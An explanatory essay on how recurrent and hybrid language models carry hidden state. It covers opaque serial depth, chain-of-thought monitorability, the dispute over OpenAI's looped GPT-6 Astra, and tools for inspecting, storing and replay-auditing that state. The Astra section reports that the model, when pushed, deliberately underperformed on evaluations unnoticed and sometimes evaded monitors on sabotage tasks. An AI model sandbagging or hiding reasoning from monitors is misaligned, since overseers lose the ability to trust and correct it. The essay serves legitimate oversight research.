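Birch's claim that a textual record provides the only continuity would also be false of this system. He could still say that a trace of an insult is not enough to make a person. Shanahan's description in terms of the suspended state includes the grudge, but his description in terms of the transcript and the program omits it.

**Mismatched state and transcript.** Suppose the program shows a user a transcript in which a baker called Tomas discusses bread, but runs the next reply from the state of Mara's conversation. In a model with only recurrent layers, the reply depends on that state and the new input, so a user who asks about flour may get a reply about the lamp from Mara's conversation. On both the cache view and the compact-state view, the user would now be talking to Mara. Keeling and Street could treat the case like a jailbreak, in which a new character replaces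 the old one without the right causal links to it. In a hybrid model, part of the past would come from each conversation, and it is unclear on any of these views who is speaking.

Researchers have tried a milder version of this mismatch by altering the state while keeping the text fixed. *Latent Introspection* (2026) adds a vector for a concept to the network's activations while it builds the cache for a fixed first turn. The researchers then remove the vector and ask the model, also in fixed words, about the injected concept. The transcript is the same with or without the injection, so a model that detects the concept has to find it in the cache. The method follows Lindsey's earlier *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which found that models could sometimes notice and name injected concepts. They also had some ability to recall earlier internal representations and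 tell them apart from the text they had read. This is good evidence that a state at odds with its text can affect what a model reports, at least in certain scenarios. It doesn't show that such mismatches arise in ordinary use, because the researchers injected the concepts deliberately.

In the table of digits, both 0, 0 and 1, 0, 0 leave the predictor certain that a 1 comes next, and no later digit can reveal which one it saw. Suppose two conversations leave Mara's model in the same state, one after an insult to her brother and one after a flood in the lighthouse. If the user asks each Mara why she is so curt, the model is equally likely to blame the insult in both conversations, but that explanation can be right only in the first. On the compact-state view, the two Maras are indistinguishable. Parfit's account distinguishes them because each has a causal chain to her own past, even though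 the chain's content has been lost, like the forgotten fear of heights. Two conversations would hardly ever leave a transformer with its full cache in the same state, because different texts leave different rows.

### What the disagreement is about

No experiment could settle the dispute in the replay case or the case of two pasts, because everyone expects the same probabilities for Mara's next word given the weights, the state and the next input. People disagree only about whether "the same character" requires the same causal history, the same pattern of behaviour or the same current state. Shanahan seems right about these cases when he argues that no hidden fact determines what a chatbot's "I" refers to, and that people will have to agree on conventions for talking about such systems. A convention could still matter a great deal, for example if a law held one character responsible for what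 another had promised.

Part of the disagreement over the cases with deleted text and swapped states is factual. If a kept state changes how Mara behaves after the text it came from is gone, Birch underestimates what passes between tokens. Beckmann and Butlin overestimate the state's importance for character if it carries plans for the next line but nothing that lasts for many turns.

An experimenter could test this by deleting the insult from Mara's conversation, then generating many continuations from the kept state and many from a state rebuilt from the edited text. If she is reliably more curt in the first set, the state has kept a trait whose cause is no longer in the text. Repeating the comparison after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 more tokens, with the same neutral replies in both sets, would show how long the trait lasts.

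## How much can a model think between readable tokens?

Mara's state would hold any grudge that outlasted its cause. An overseer also needs to know what the network could do with the grudge before any of that work appeared as text. To turn it into a plan against the user, the network would have to find an idea, notice what is wrong with it, change it and check it again, with each step using the result of the last. If a network can run a long series of such steps without writing them out, a reader sees only the final result.

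How much a model can think between two readable tokens depends on how many computing steps it can run one after another, not on the size of its carried state. Kimi K3's recurrent matrices take up about 232 megabytes, but holding a fact for a million tokens takes no reasoning.

### Why transformers write long calculations down

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In July 2025, Korbak and about forty colleagues published a position paper on *monitorability*, or how well an overseer can tell from this text what a model is doing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) restates the position paper's central argument that a transformer can do a long series of dependent steps only by writing out its reasoning.

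Tomek Korbak explains why in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. A result computed in an upper layer can influence lower layers at later positions only through the visible tokens the network samples. The KV cache doesn't remove this limit, because later positions can use a cached result only in layers above the one that computed it.

Suppose a user asks Mara for the result of 200 calculations, each of which needs the one before, and there is no shortcut. If each layer can do one calculation, a network of 60 layers can do 60 in a single pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result at least three times before it can give the answer.

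The argument limits how many consecutive steps a model can compute between readable tokens, but not how much it can compute in total. A pass over a long conversation does a vast amount of computing in parallel, so a problem that splits into independent pieces may need no written reasoning. Planning seems harder to split. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to a standard problem in which an agent must choose a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits with few consecutive steps can't solve it in general. Such results describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't tell us how long a plan a particular model can make in one pass.

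By this argument, intermediate results must pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens. Whether they can depends on how developers train the network.

### Counting the steps

Designs differ in what a layer contains, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from complexity theory instead of counting layers. They break the network's computation into gates, which are simple operations on at most two numbers, and find the longest path through them. For example, adding eight numbers takes three levels of gates, which add four pairs, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n levels, rounded up.

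They then mark some points in the computation as interpretable, such as the input and output tokens. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through an interpretable point. Because many circuits can compute the same function, the definition uses the shallowest one. It also limits the circuit's size, since otherwise a table listing every input's answer would make any network look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, so published figures are upper bounds.

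Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more specific version, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first published in September 2026. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

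depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Take a network with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 1,048,576 tokens. The bracket comes to 4 × 12 + 20 + 17 = 85. Most of those 85 levels come from adding up long lists of numbers.

| Step within one layer | Numbers to add up | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Form the queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 12 |
| Score a query against a key | 128 | 7 |
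| Add up the values from all the tokens | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Merge the results of the heads | 4,096 | 12 |
| Widen the vector in the feedforward part | 4,096 | 12 |
| Narrow it again | 16,384 | 14 |
| Other operations, such as products and normalising | | 8 |
| Total | | 85 |

Sixty such layers give a depth of 5,100. The length of the text hardly matters, since even a text of one token would give 3,900. Doubling the width adds only 4 levels per layer, or 240 in total. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

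Running the same layers on a token twice gives the same depth as doubling the layers, so two loops give a depth of 10,200. If only 20 of the 60 layers loop twice, the total is 80 layers' worth, or 6,800. Latent feedback increases depth far more. It feeds the network's internal vector into the next pass, either along with the token or instead of it, so the path can continue from one pass to the next without going through the token. After 1,000 passes, the depth is 5.1 million. This holds even if the model also writes a readable token at every pass, because the vector bypasses the token.

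A model that writes 10,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning also does about 51 million levels of serial computation by the same count, but that computation passes through a readable token every 5,100 levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want systems of this kind, with high serial depth and low *opaque* serial depth.

Absolute depth figures depend heavily on the counting method. For Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate a bound of 4,490 by hand, while Redwood Research gets 1,954 with more permissive gates and a tighter arrangement. The approximate formula gives 1,976. A depth figure is therefore useful mainly for comparison with others computed the same way.

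### What counts as readable

The result also depends on which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide. An evaluator could check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point, or look at how the network was trained. If developers trained it to imitate human text at that point, the tokens should mean roughly what people take them to mean, though strong training towards other goals makes this less likely.

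Sheffield and colleagues build their standard on the training history. A token counts as readable if three conditions hold.

- The network learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images.
- Developers haven't added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, alongside those learned from that material.
- Developers haven't directly altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

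They add that no gradient may flow back through the token during training. Such a gradient would adjust the token to help the next pass, regardless of how a person would interpret it.

This standard lets a company work out a model's depth before training it, but it ignores much of what happens to the text afterwards. If reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, turns the model's chain of thought into gibberish, the depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to stay legible, but decided against it because companies would then have a reason to train their models to write clean English, which could make the reasoning look more honest than it is.

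### Why a recurrent state adds little depth

Recurrent networks may fail this test because they pass an unreadable state from every token to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on the depth of recurrent layers grows in proportion to L + T, where T is the number of tokens, so with a million tokens the path could be millions of levels long. Sheffield and colleagues classify Mamba's depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's. This is compatible with the bound, which covers recurrent layers in general, because Mamba's linear update allows a much shallower circuit.

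Recall the toy rule h_t = 0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t, and give it the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. Step by step from zero, the state goes to 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625. Now write each step as a pair (a, b), meaning "multiply the state by a and add b". The four steps are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 1). Two steps in a row make another step of the same form:

(a₁, b₁) followed by (a₂, b₂) = (a₂a₁, a₂b₁ + b₂)

The first two steps combine into (0.25, 0.5) and the last two into (0.25, 1.5). A computer can do both at once. Combining the results gives (0.0625, 1.625), and applying that to a state of zero gives 1.625, as before. The grouping doesn't change the result, a property called *associativity*. Four steps therefore take two rounds, and 1,048,576 steps take 20. Attention also needs 20 rounds to add up its values over a text of that length.

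The network has to repeat this in every layer, because each layer's coefficients depend on the outputs of the layer below. But the total grows with about 20 times the number of layers, not with a million.

DeltaNet, the design behind K3's recurrent layers, works the same way with matrices. Its erase-and-write rule rearranges into S_t = A_t S_{t−1} + B_t, where

A_t = α_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) and B_t = β_t k_t v_tᵀ

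and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. Neither A_t nor B_t depends on the state, so the steps combine as before. Each round now involves multiplying matrices, and with keys of 128 numbers that takes about eight levels. Twenty rounds take about 160. If 45 of the 60 layers in the example were DeltaNet layers, the total would rise from 5,100 to roughly 11,400, slightly more than looping the whole network twice. That is an estimate from one simple arrangement, and a better circuit might be shallower.

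The older recurrent rule h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t) has no known shortcut of this kind. Composing two steps nests one tanh inside another, which no single step of the same form can reproduce, so the formula gets longer with every token. Latent feedback has the same problem on a larger scale, because each step is a full pass through the network.

A Mamba layer computes its update rule without using its current state, so it can accumulate a lot of information about Mara but can't reason from one conclusion to the next. A large recurrent state could preserve her grudge for a long time, but between two tokens the network could do little more with it than a deeper transformer could.

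### Opaque memory and changing weights

Redwood Research's classification covers most designs that carry a state and several that don't, including *text diffusion* models. These revise many tokens at once over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right.

| Design | Opaque serial depth compared with one ordinary pass |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning, with any summaries, memories or messages between agents also in text | The same |
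| Text diffusion that passes only tokens from step to step | The same |
| Mamba, DeltaNet and hybrids such as Kimi K3 | Moderately higher |
| Looped transformer | Multiplied by the number of loops |
| Looped transformer whose loops share one cache | Grows in proportion to the number of tokens |
| Latent feedback, or reasoning in invented tokens | Multiplied by the number of reasoning steps |
| Test-time training during a conversation | Grows with the number of updates |
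| Memories stored as vectors and read back later | Set by the longest chain of memories |

Normally each loop writes its own cache rows, and a later token can use them only from the same point in the computation onward. If the loops share rows, the first loop on the next token can read what the last loop wrote for this one. Information can then pass through the loops again with each token, much as it does with latent feedback.

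Vector memories have a similar effect over a longer time. If a model reads a stored vector, thinks further and stores the result, the chain can keep growing across conversations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that no formula based on layers, width and text length can bound it. Redwood Research is less worried about these slow loops than about fast ones, and describes an alternative definition that would ignore loops taking a day or a week per step. Copying the final state of a purely linear recurrent network into a new conversation amounts to running the network on one longer text. By the argument about rounds, this adds very little.

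Test-time training is the most debatable entry. Each update uses results from the top of the network to change its weights, which later passes then use. Sheffield and colleagues count every update made during a conversation as part of the opaque path, but they say other definitions could reasonably treat the simplest version differently. In that version, the model just takes a training step on the text it has read, and nothing trains it to make those steps useful for passing information to later passes.

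They have less doubt about TTT-E2E, the design by Tandon and colleagues, because its original training passes gradients through the updates, which trains the network to store useful information in its weights. But TTT-E2E updates only once per 1,000 tokens, so over 100,000 tokens it would make 100 updates, while a model with latent feedback would make 100,000 handovers. TTT-E2E's updates also change only the last quarter of the network's blocks, so the path cannot return to earlier blocks.

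### Figures for existing models, and where the measure fails

Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning whose depth exceeds 17,000, and would be surprised if any company's unpublished model had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights active for each token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and developers divide it between model size and data in the usual proportions, depth will grow by about 22 per cent a year, doubling every three to four years. On that trend, looping a network twice increases depth as much as three to four years of growth would, and 1,000 steps of latent feedback increase it as much as about 34 years would.

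Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower than other models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to get a depth of 4,096 for a design with 11 billion active weights, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The sub-networks run in parallel, so adding more of them barely increases the depth. But part of the gap comes from the researchers' choice to give their design 28 layers.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of two models that stand out from the trend in Redwood Research's data. Its figure is unusually high because each of its 61 layers runs two balancing procedures of about 100 levels each, or about 12,200 levels in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no trained weights, so it can't be doing any hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in the definition. Without these procedures, the longest path is 25 per cent shorter.

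Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Its DeltaNet layers learn and lengthen the path, so Redwood Research finds it somewhat concerning, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking ordinary layers. That seems right, since much of K3's extra depth comes from multiplying long chains of matrices in a fixed pattern, which gives the network fewer chances to do something different at each level. Redwood Research suggests trying a measure that weights each part of a path by how much computation happens there, which might be an improvement.

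One limitation of the measure is that it doesn't account for how hard text is to follow. A diffusion model that revises thousands of tokens at each step counts as shallow, although Redwood Research suspects its intermediate drafts would be much harder to follow than ordinary reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the related point that a readable token is a snapshot of the computation and doesn't necessarily explain it.

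When a group of agents exchanges vectors instead of text, the amount of hidden thinking increases greatly, though the longest path may hardly grow if each agent is already deep. Redwood Research therefore proposes a second measure, the total computation done by any set of models that communicate without readable text. This total is already high for a single ordinary transformer, because a full pass over a long conversation takes a great deal of computation.

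### The case of GPT-6 Astra

This theoretical worry became a public dispute when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September 2026. Earlier that week, the technology publication The Information had reported that part of the model used looping. Kahn (2026) collected the reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Others were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself.

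A looped model can still write a chain of thought, because the loops take place within the processing of each token. Astra writes one, and OpenAI monitors it. Kahn makes looping sound more drastic than it is when he writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture. Kahn reports that OpenAI's researchers also said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible.

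If Pachocki is right, Astra is nowhere near the millions of levels that latent feedback would bring. But "a factor of two" could mean anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth, which OpenAI hasn't published. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be up to two or three times as deep as those models.

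MBaert argued in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) that if Astra's loops shared a cache, the path could continue from one token to the next, so limiting the depth of one pass would no longer limit the path's length. MBaert also asked several OpenAI models to follow lists of variable assignments with visible reasoning switched off. At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle lists about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, could.

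MBaert says this proves nothing by itself. One reason for caution is that the assignments include steps such as d = d + 3 and d = a + d. These additions can be combined in any grouping, just as Mamba's updates can, so a network could learn to work through a long list with little depth. A test whose steps had no such shortcut would be more informative.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the cause is less clear than the effect. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks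 that need little reasoning. OpenAI also says that Astra misbehaves less often than its predecessor in ordinary use.

Astra's monitorability also fell in tests that did not encourage evasion. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI found a decrease in its standard evaluations, which include conditions where nobody interferes with what the model shows its monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, the safety document published with the model, as describing a "substantial decrease".

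These evaluations follow a method that Guan, Wang and colleagues developed at OpenAI before Astra and described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor reads the chain of thought and tries to answer a question to which the testers already know the answer, such as whether they changed something in the prompt, which steps led the model to a correct answer, or whether the response has a certain property. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes how the company used these tests to study the effects of longer reasoning, reinforcement learning and pretraining. A model of ordinary depth can still do badly on the tests, because they measure what a reader can find out, whereas depth measures what the network could do without writing it down.

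Nobody outside OpenAI can say why Astra scored worse, and the safety overview doesn't give a cause or mention the architecture. In the November version of their paper, Sheffield and colleagues still call the cause unclear, though they think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki points to other causes. The two explanations may overlap, since a model can leave a step out of its text only if it can do that step silently. OpenAI's inference about tasks that need little reasoning is consistent with a limit on depth, but it doesn't show that Astra's limit is higher than Sol's. The direct test would be to train two models that differ only in how many loops they use and give both the same evaluations.

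### Proposals for disclosure

The two sides of the dispute had recently agreed with each other. TNW (2026) points out that both had helped to write the position paper of July 2025. Government researchers had also taken up the concern by then. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which Sheffield and colleagues cite for the claim that some architectural changes could make chains of thought significantly harder to monitor.

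A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) recommended that companies publicly report the depth of their leading models, share their evidence about monitorability with outside experts who can run their own tests, and publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The proposal covers any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. An architecture is easier to abandon at that stage than after release.

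Companies could do much of this without revealing their designs. An outside evaluator would interview employees, who could also report false claims to the evaluator. The company would publish its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, with both calculated by the same method. Using one method avoids the problem that gave Gemma 3 1B depths of both 4,490 and 1,954, and it stops a company from searching for a shallow circuit only for its own model. For Astra, a comparison that anyone could check would replace the one with GPT-4, whose depth is secret.

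The most obvious objection is commercial, because disclosing even a single ratio gives competitors some information. Looping can save money, and Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Redwood Research concedes that its plan involves sharing some intellectual property but argues that the public interest outweighs this.

A stronger objection is that depth may be the wrong thing to measure. If Pachocki is right about the causes, Astra's reported depth would have looked unremarkable even as its monitorability fell substantially. Redwood Research responds that companies should publish both kinds of evidence. It also suggests measuring what models can do without writing any reasoning, and checking whether a new architecture raises that ability faster than overall ability. But those results depend on how hard the testers try to bring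 the ability out, and they are available only after training, whereas a company can calculate depth in advance.

The figure can also go out of date. A company could train a model to run with many loops, release it with two and raise the number later without changing the weights. For this reason, Redwood Research asks for reports about every six months that give both a typical depth and the greatest depth among models in real use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications.

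## Can overseers inspect, store or reset the state itself?

An overseer can know a model's depth without knowing what state it is carrying in a particular conversation. If Mara turns curt and nothing in the transcript explains why, the overseer could try to read the carried state, compare it with a stored copy, or clear it and start again. All three require access to the weights and control of the software that runs them, so for most commercial models only the developer can do them.

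### Tools made for transformers

Most tools for inspecting language models were developed on transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three of these tools on Mamba and RWKV and found that they mostly worked.

Some methods for inspecting transformers also work on recurrent and state-space models. The *tuned lens* is a small trained map for each layer that converts the layer's vector into a guess at the next token. As in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer. Another method is meant to detect knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Researchers trained a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights to answer wrongly whenever the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They fitted a simple classifier to the internal vectors from easy "Alice" questions and applied it to hard "Bob"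 questions. Given a true and a false example, the classifier ranked the true one higher 76 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for a similar transformer. On two of the eleven tasks, the Mamba classifier did no better than guessing.

Both tools read the residual stream, which recurrent models have too. For the third, steering, Paulo and colleagues also tried changing the recurrent state itself. They took the state after the prompt "Use French", subtracted the state after "Write in English", and added half the difference to the state once, just before the reply. A 7-billion-weight RWKV model then wrote its story about dogs in French. Steering a transformer this way usually means adding a vector at every token. The evidence for changing a story's content comes from only a handful of samples, and they didn't test methods that trace a computation through the network's parts.

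*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published in November, still treats as open questions how recurrent states store information and how to trace causes from one update to the next. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found one obstacle. They identified a set of heads in Mamba-2 that respond strongly to line breaks and to the start of a text, and showed that disabling them affected the model. Disabling an almost entirely different set of heads had at least as large an effect. Someone searching for the part of the network that holds Mara's grudge might therefore find several candidates that all pass the same test.

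### Reading a recurrent state

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) makes the most direct attempt to read the state, by adapting the *Jacobian lens*, a method from work on transformers. The method measures, across 1,000 passages of text, how a small change in each number of the state would change the network's final vectors at the current token and later ones. Averaging these measurements gives a fixed map from a state to a ranked list of words the model is poised to produce. The procedure never trains on the concepts the researchers later look for.

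One test prompt was "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, but the model has to work out where the landmark is. In layer 28 of Mamba-2, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, the word fell out of the top 100 in every layer while the model read "its northern border". An overseer using only the older kind of lens, which reads the residual stream, would have missed the city for several tokens.

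The table shows how reliably each lens recovered known intermediate concepts in Mamba-2. A score of 1 is perfect. For the last column, the researchers scrambled the order of the state's numbers before reading them.

| Task | Residual stream | State | Both | Both, state scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several linked facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
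| Correcting typos | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.350 |
| Word association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.092 |

A blank reading is weak evidence that the state is empty. In a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" never entered the state lens's top 100, yet the model correctly gave the month's number, 5. After Mamba-1 processed lists of 80 words, the lens showed about 7.5 of the words, compared with 0.3 when the researchers had read only some of the layers. Full coverage also requires very large maps. For a state like the illustrative one, the map for one layer turns 81,920 numbers into 2,560, so written out in full the maps for 63 layers would hold about 13 billion numbers, nearly five times as many as the model's weights.

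Some models can report the contents of their own state. When researchers inserted a word into the state and prompted the model to name it, Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid, did so in 93 of 99 trials and Mamba-3 in 49 of 101, but Mamba-1 never did. The prompt already contained the start of an answer, so the trials don't show that a model would notice such a word unprompted.

### What each part of a hybrid carries

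An overseer of a hybrid model also needs to know which store matters for which behaviour. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had models read a context, kept only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. These are the success rates for Qwen3.5 with 4 billion weights.

| Task | Cache and state | Cache only | State only |
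|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a small dictionary | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the requested language | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Speak as the persona described | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

With only the cache, the 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 could still name the language it had been told to use in 90 per cent of trials, but it answered ordinary questions in that language about 1 per cent of the time.

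Wiping one store puts a model in a condition it never met in training, which could itself cause some of the damage. The researchers therefore also ran the swap test on information stated openly in the text, combining the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. In both Qwen3.5 models, every answer took its dictionary value from the cache's context and its language from the state's context. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) finds a similar division using other methods, with attention contributing more to precise recall and recurrent layers more to combining information across a text.

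This is the best evidence so far that a recurrent state can carry a character's manner. However, the personas were stock figures such as a pirate and a wizard, a neutral question came immediately after the description, and the swap covered language but not persona. In Falcon-H1 with 34 billion weights, the cache alone preserved the persona 33 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent for the state alone. Nobody tested whether a mood lasts for thousands of tokens. Replaying the context would also recover the persona, since the model had read it there.

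### Reading between loops

Looped models allow a different kind of inspection. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of loops, so its last layers can turn the working state into a prediction after any loop. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, did this after each of 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions. Each prediction is exactly what the model would output if it stopped at that loop. On a question about how to classify starfish, which included the fact that they aren't fish, Huginn first leaned towards "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm".

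In 32 per cent of cases, one answer led for at least three loops before another overtook it and won. In 72 per cent of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, and in 52 per cent the new answer was correct. To check that the pattern reflected difficulty, the researchers replaced the wrong options with obviously unrelated ones. The model's probabilities took 54 per cent more loops to settle with the plausible options than with the unrelated ones. The researchers didn't edit the working state to see whether the final answer changed. Their readout is exact only about the next output. It gives the probabilities of four answers after loop 10, but not the reasons for them.

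*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) gives more reason for scepticism. On arithmetic questions, two decoding methods gave different results for the same Huginn state, taken after the first layer of a loop. One produced mostly digits and the other general words such as "answer" and "clarification". Cui and Ye decoded only the state at the end of each loop, which Huginn's last layers were trained to take as input.

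The Jacobian lens also has a limited range here. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that on Huginn it reads reliably no more than one or two loops before the point it was fitted for. When they used too few lenses, concepts seemed to build up from loop to loop, but the build-up disappeared when they used one lens per loop. On Ouro, another looped model, the prediction after the third loop already matched the final one for 92 per cent of tokens. A monitor could log the readouts and concentrate on the other 8 per cent, where the fourth loop changed the prediction. This suggestion is an inference from their figures, and following it would locate the extra processing without explaining it.

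### Describing a vector in words

A ranked list of words is hard to interpret when the content is a plan or an attitude. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two language models together. The first turns an internal vector into a written description, and the second turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair for closely rebuilding the original vector, so a description that leaves out something important should score worse. In tests on a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents with these descriptions did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

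A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make verifiably false claims about the text the model has read, and that training doesn't reduce the rate. As the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, wording that lets the second model pick out the right vector may tell a person little about what the vector does. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers, such as whether a hint had misled the model or whether the model had silently made something up. Their changes to the method reduced the false claims and let it draw on several layers and positions at once. Longer training improved results on every test at first, then made some worse.

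Redwood Research doesn't count such descriptions as readable points when it measures depth, because training pushes the descriptions to encode vectors. The descriptions also start from the residual stream, so extending them to a recurrent state would mean describing 81,920 numbers per layer in the illustrative model, compared with 2,560 in a residual vector.

### One state or many rows

A fixed-size state is arguably easier to study than a growing cache because a purely recurrent model keeps the past in one object. An overseer can subtract one conversation's state from another's or, as in the French story, edit the state at a single point. In a transformer, the trace of an insult may be spread across thousands of later rows of the cache.

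A researcher can hide the row for one token in a cache and see whether the reply changes, but a state has no such rows, and its raw numbers mean little by themselves. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports that the state of a small Mamba trained to recall pairs showed no visible pattern, but that projecting the numbers onto the vocabulary recovered the table of pairs.

The transcript is a better record of what a model read than either its fixed state or its cache. But the hybrid results suggest that the fixed state may be the better place to look for a lasting manner. A hybrid's overseer has to examine both the state and the cache, and Wang and Reid's readings of Nemotron left out the cache.

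### What it costs to keep copies

The illustrative state takes 10.5 megabytes. Saving it after every token of a 100,000-token conversation would take about 1.05 terabytes, while saving it after every thousandth token would take 1.05 gigabytes.

| What the operator keeps for 100,000 tokens | Size |
|---|---|
| Transcript, at four bytes per token | 0.4 MB |
| Illustrative state, every 1,000th token | 1.05 GB |
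| Illustrative state, every token | 1.05 TB |
| Kimi K3's recurrent part, every 1,000th token | 23 GB |
| Kimi K3's recurrent part, every token | 23 TB |
| Kimi K3's cache, one copy at the end | 2.8 GB |
| Plain transformer's cache, one copy at the end | 65.5 GB |

Overseers need to save only the final cache, because it contains every earlier one. For the plain transformer, 65.5 gigabytes therefore stores all 100,000 states. The same space holds copies of the example recurrent state taken every 16 tokens.

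For a provider with a million such conversations, transcripts would take 0.4 terabytes and snapshots at every thousandth token about 1.05 petabytes. If the conditions for replay hold, the snapshots only save time, since an investigator can start from the nearest earlier one and rerun at most 999 tokens.

When the conditions fail, whatever is missing, such as a state file, the deleted text or a seed, is usually small enough to store. The operator needs snapshots when it can't list everything that entered the state or doesn't trust the list. Snapshots are useless without the model's weights, so an operator that retires a model has to store its weights too. These recommendations are based on how the state updates and on the arithmetic, not on a published standard.

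Stored states also need the same protection as transcripts. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt short passages almost word for word from a Mamba state, so deleting a user's conversation while keeping snapshots of the state may not delete what the user wrote.

### Checking a conversation by replay

In a replay audit, the auditor could load the recorded starting state, feed in the tokens, apply any logged deletions, and compare the result with each snapshot, allowing for rounding. If the states agree at token 40,000 and differ at 41,000, something missing from the record changed the state in between.

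Snapshots can miss a brief intrusion. If somebody alters the state 500 tokens before the next snapshot, about 61 per cent of the change remains in an entry with a decay factor of 0.999, but practically none remains at 0.9. The altered state may still have influenced the words Mara produced in the meantime, so the auditor should also check whether the recorded tokens fit the recomputed probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues' method does this for ordinary transformers, but applying it to recurrent models is an extrapolation.

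Afendulev and colleagues report that most public implementations of hybrid layers use a restored recurrent state only when the next input is a single token. If the program feeds in a longer chunk, the layer starts from zeros without an error message. An auditor who resumed from the snapshot at token 40,000 and fed in the next 1,000 tokens at once would then find a mismatch that the audit itself had caused.

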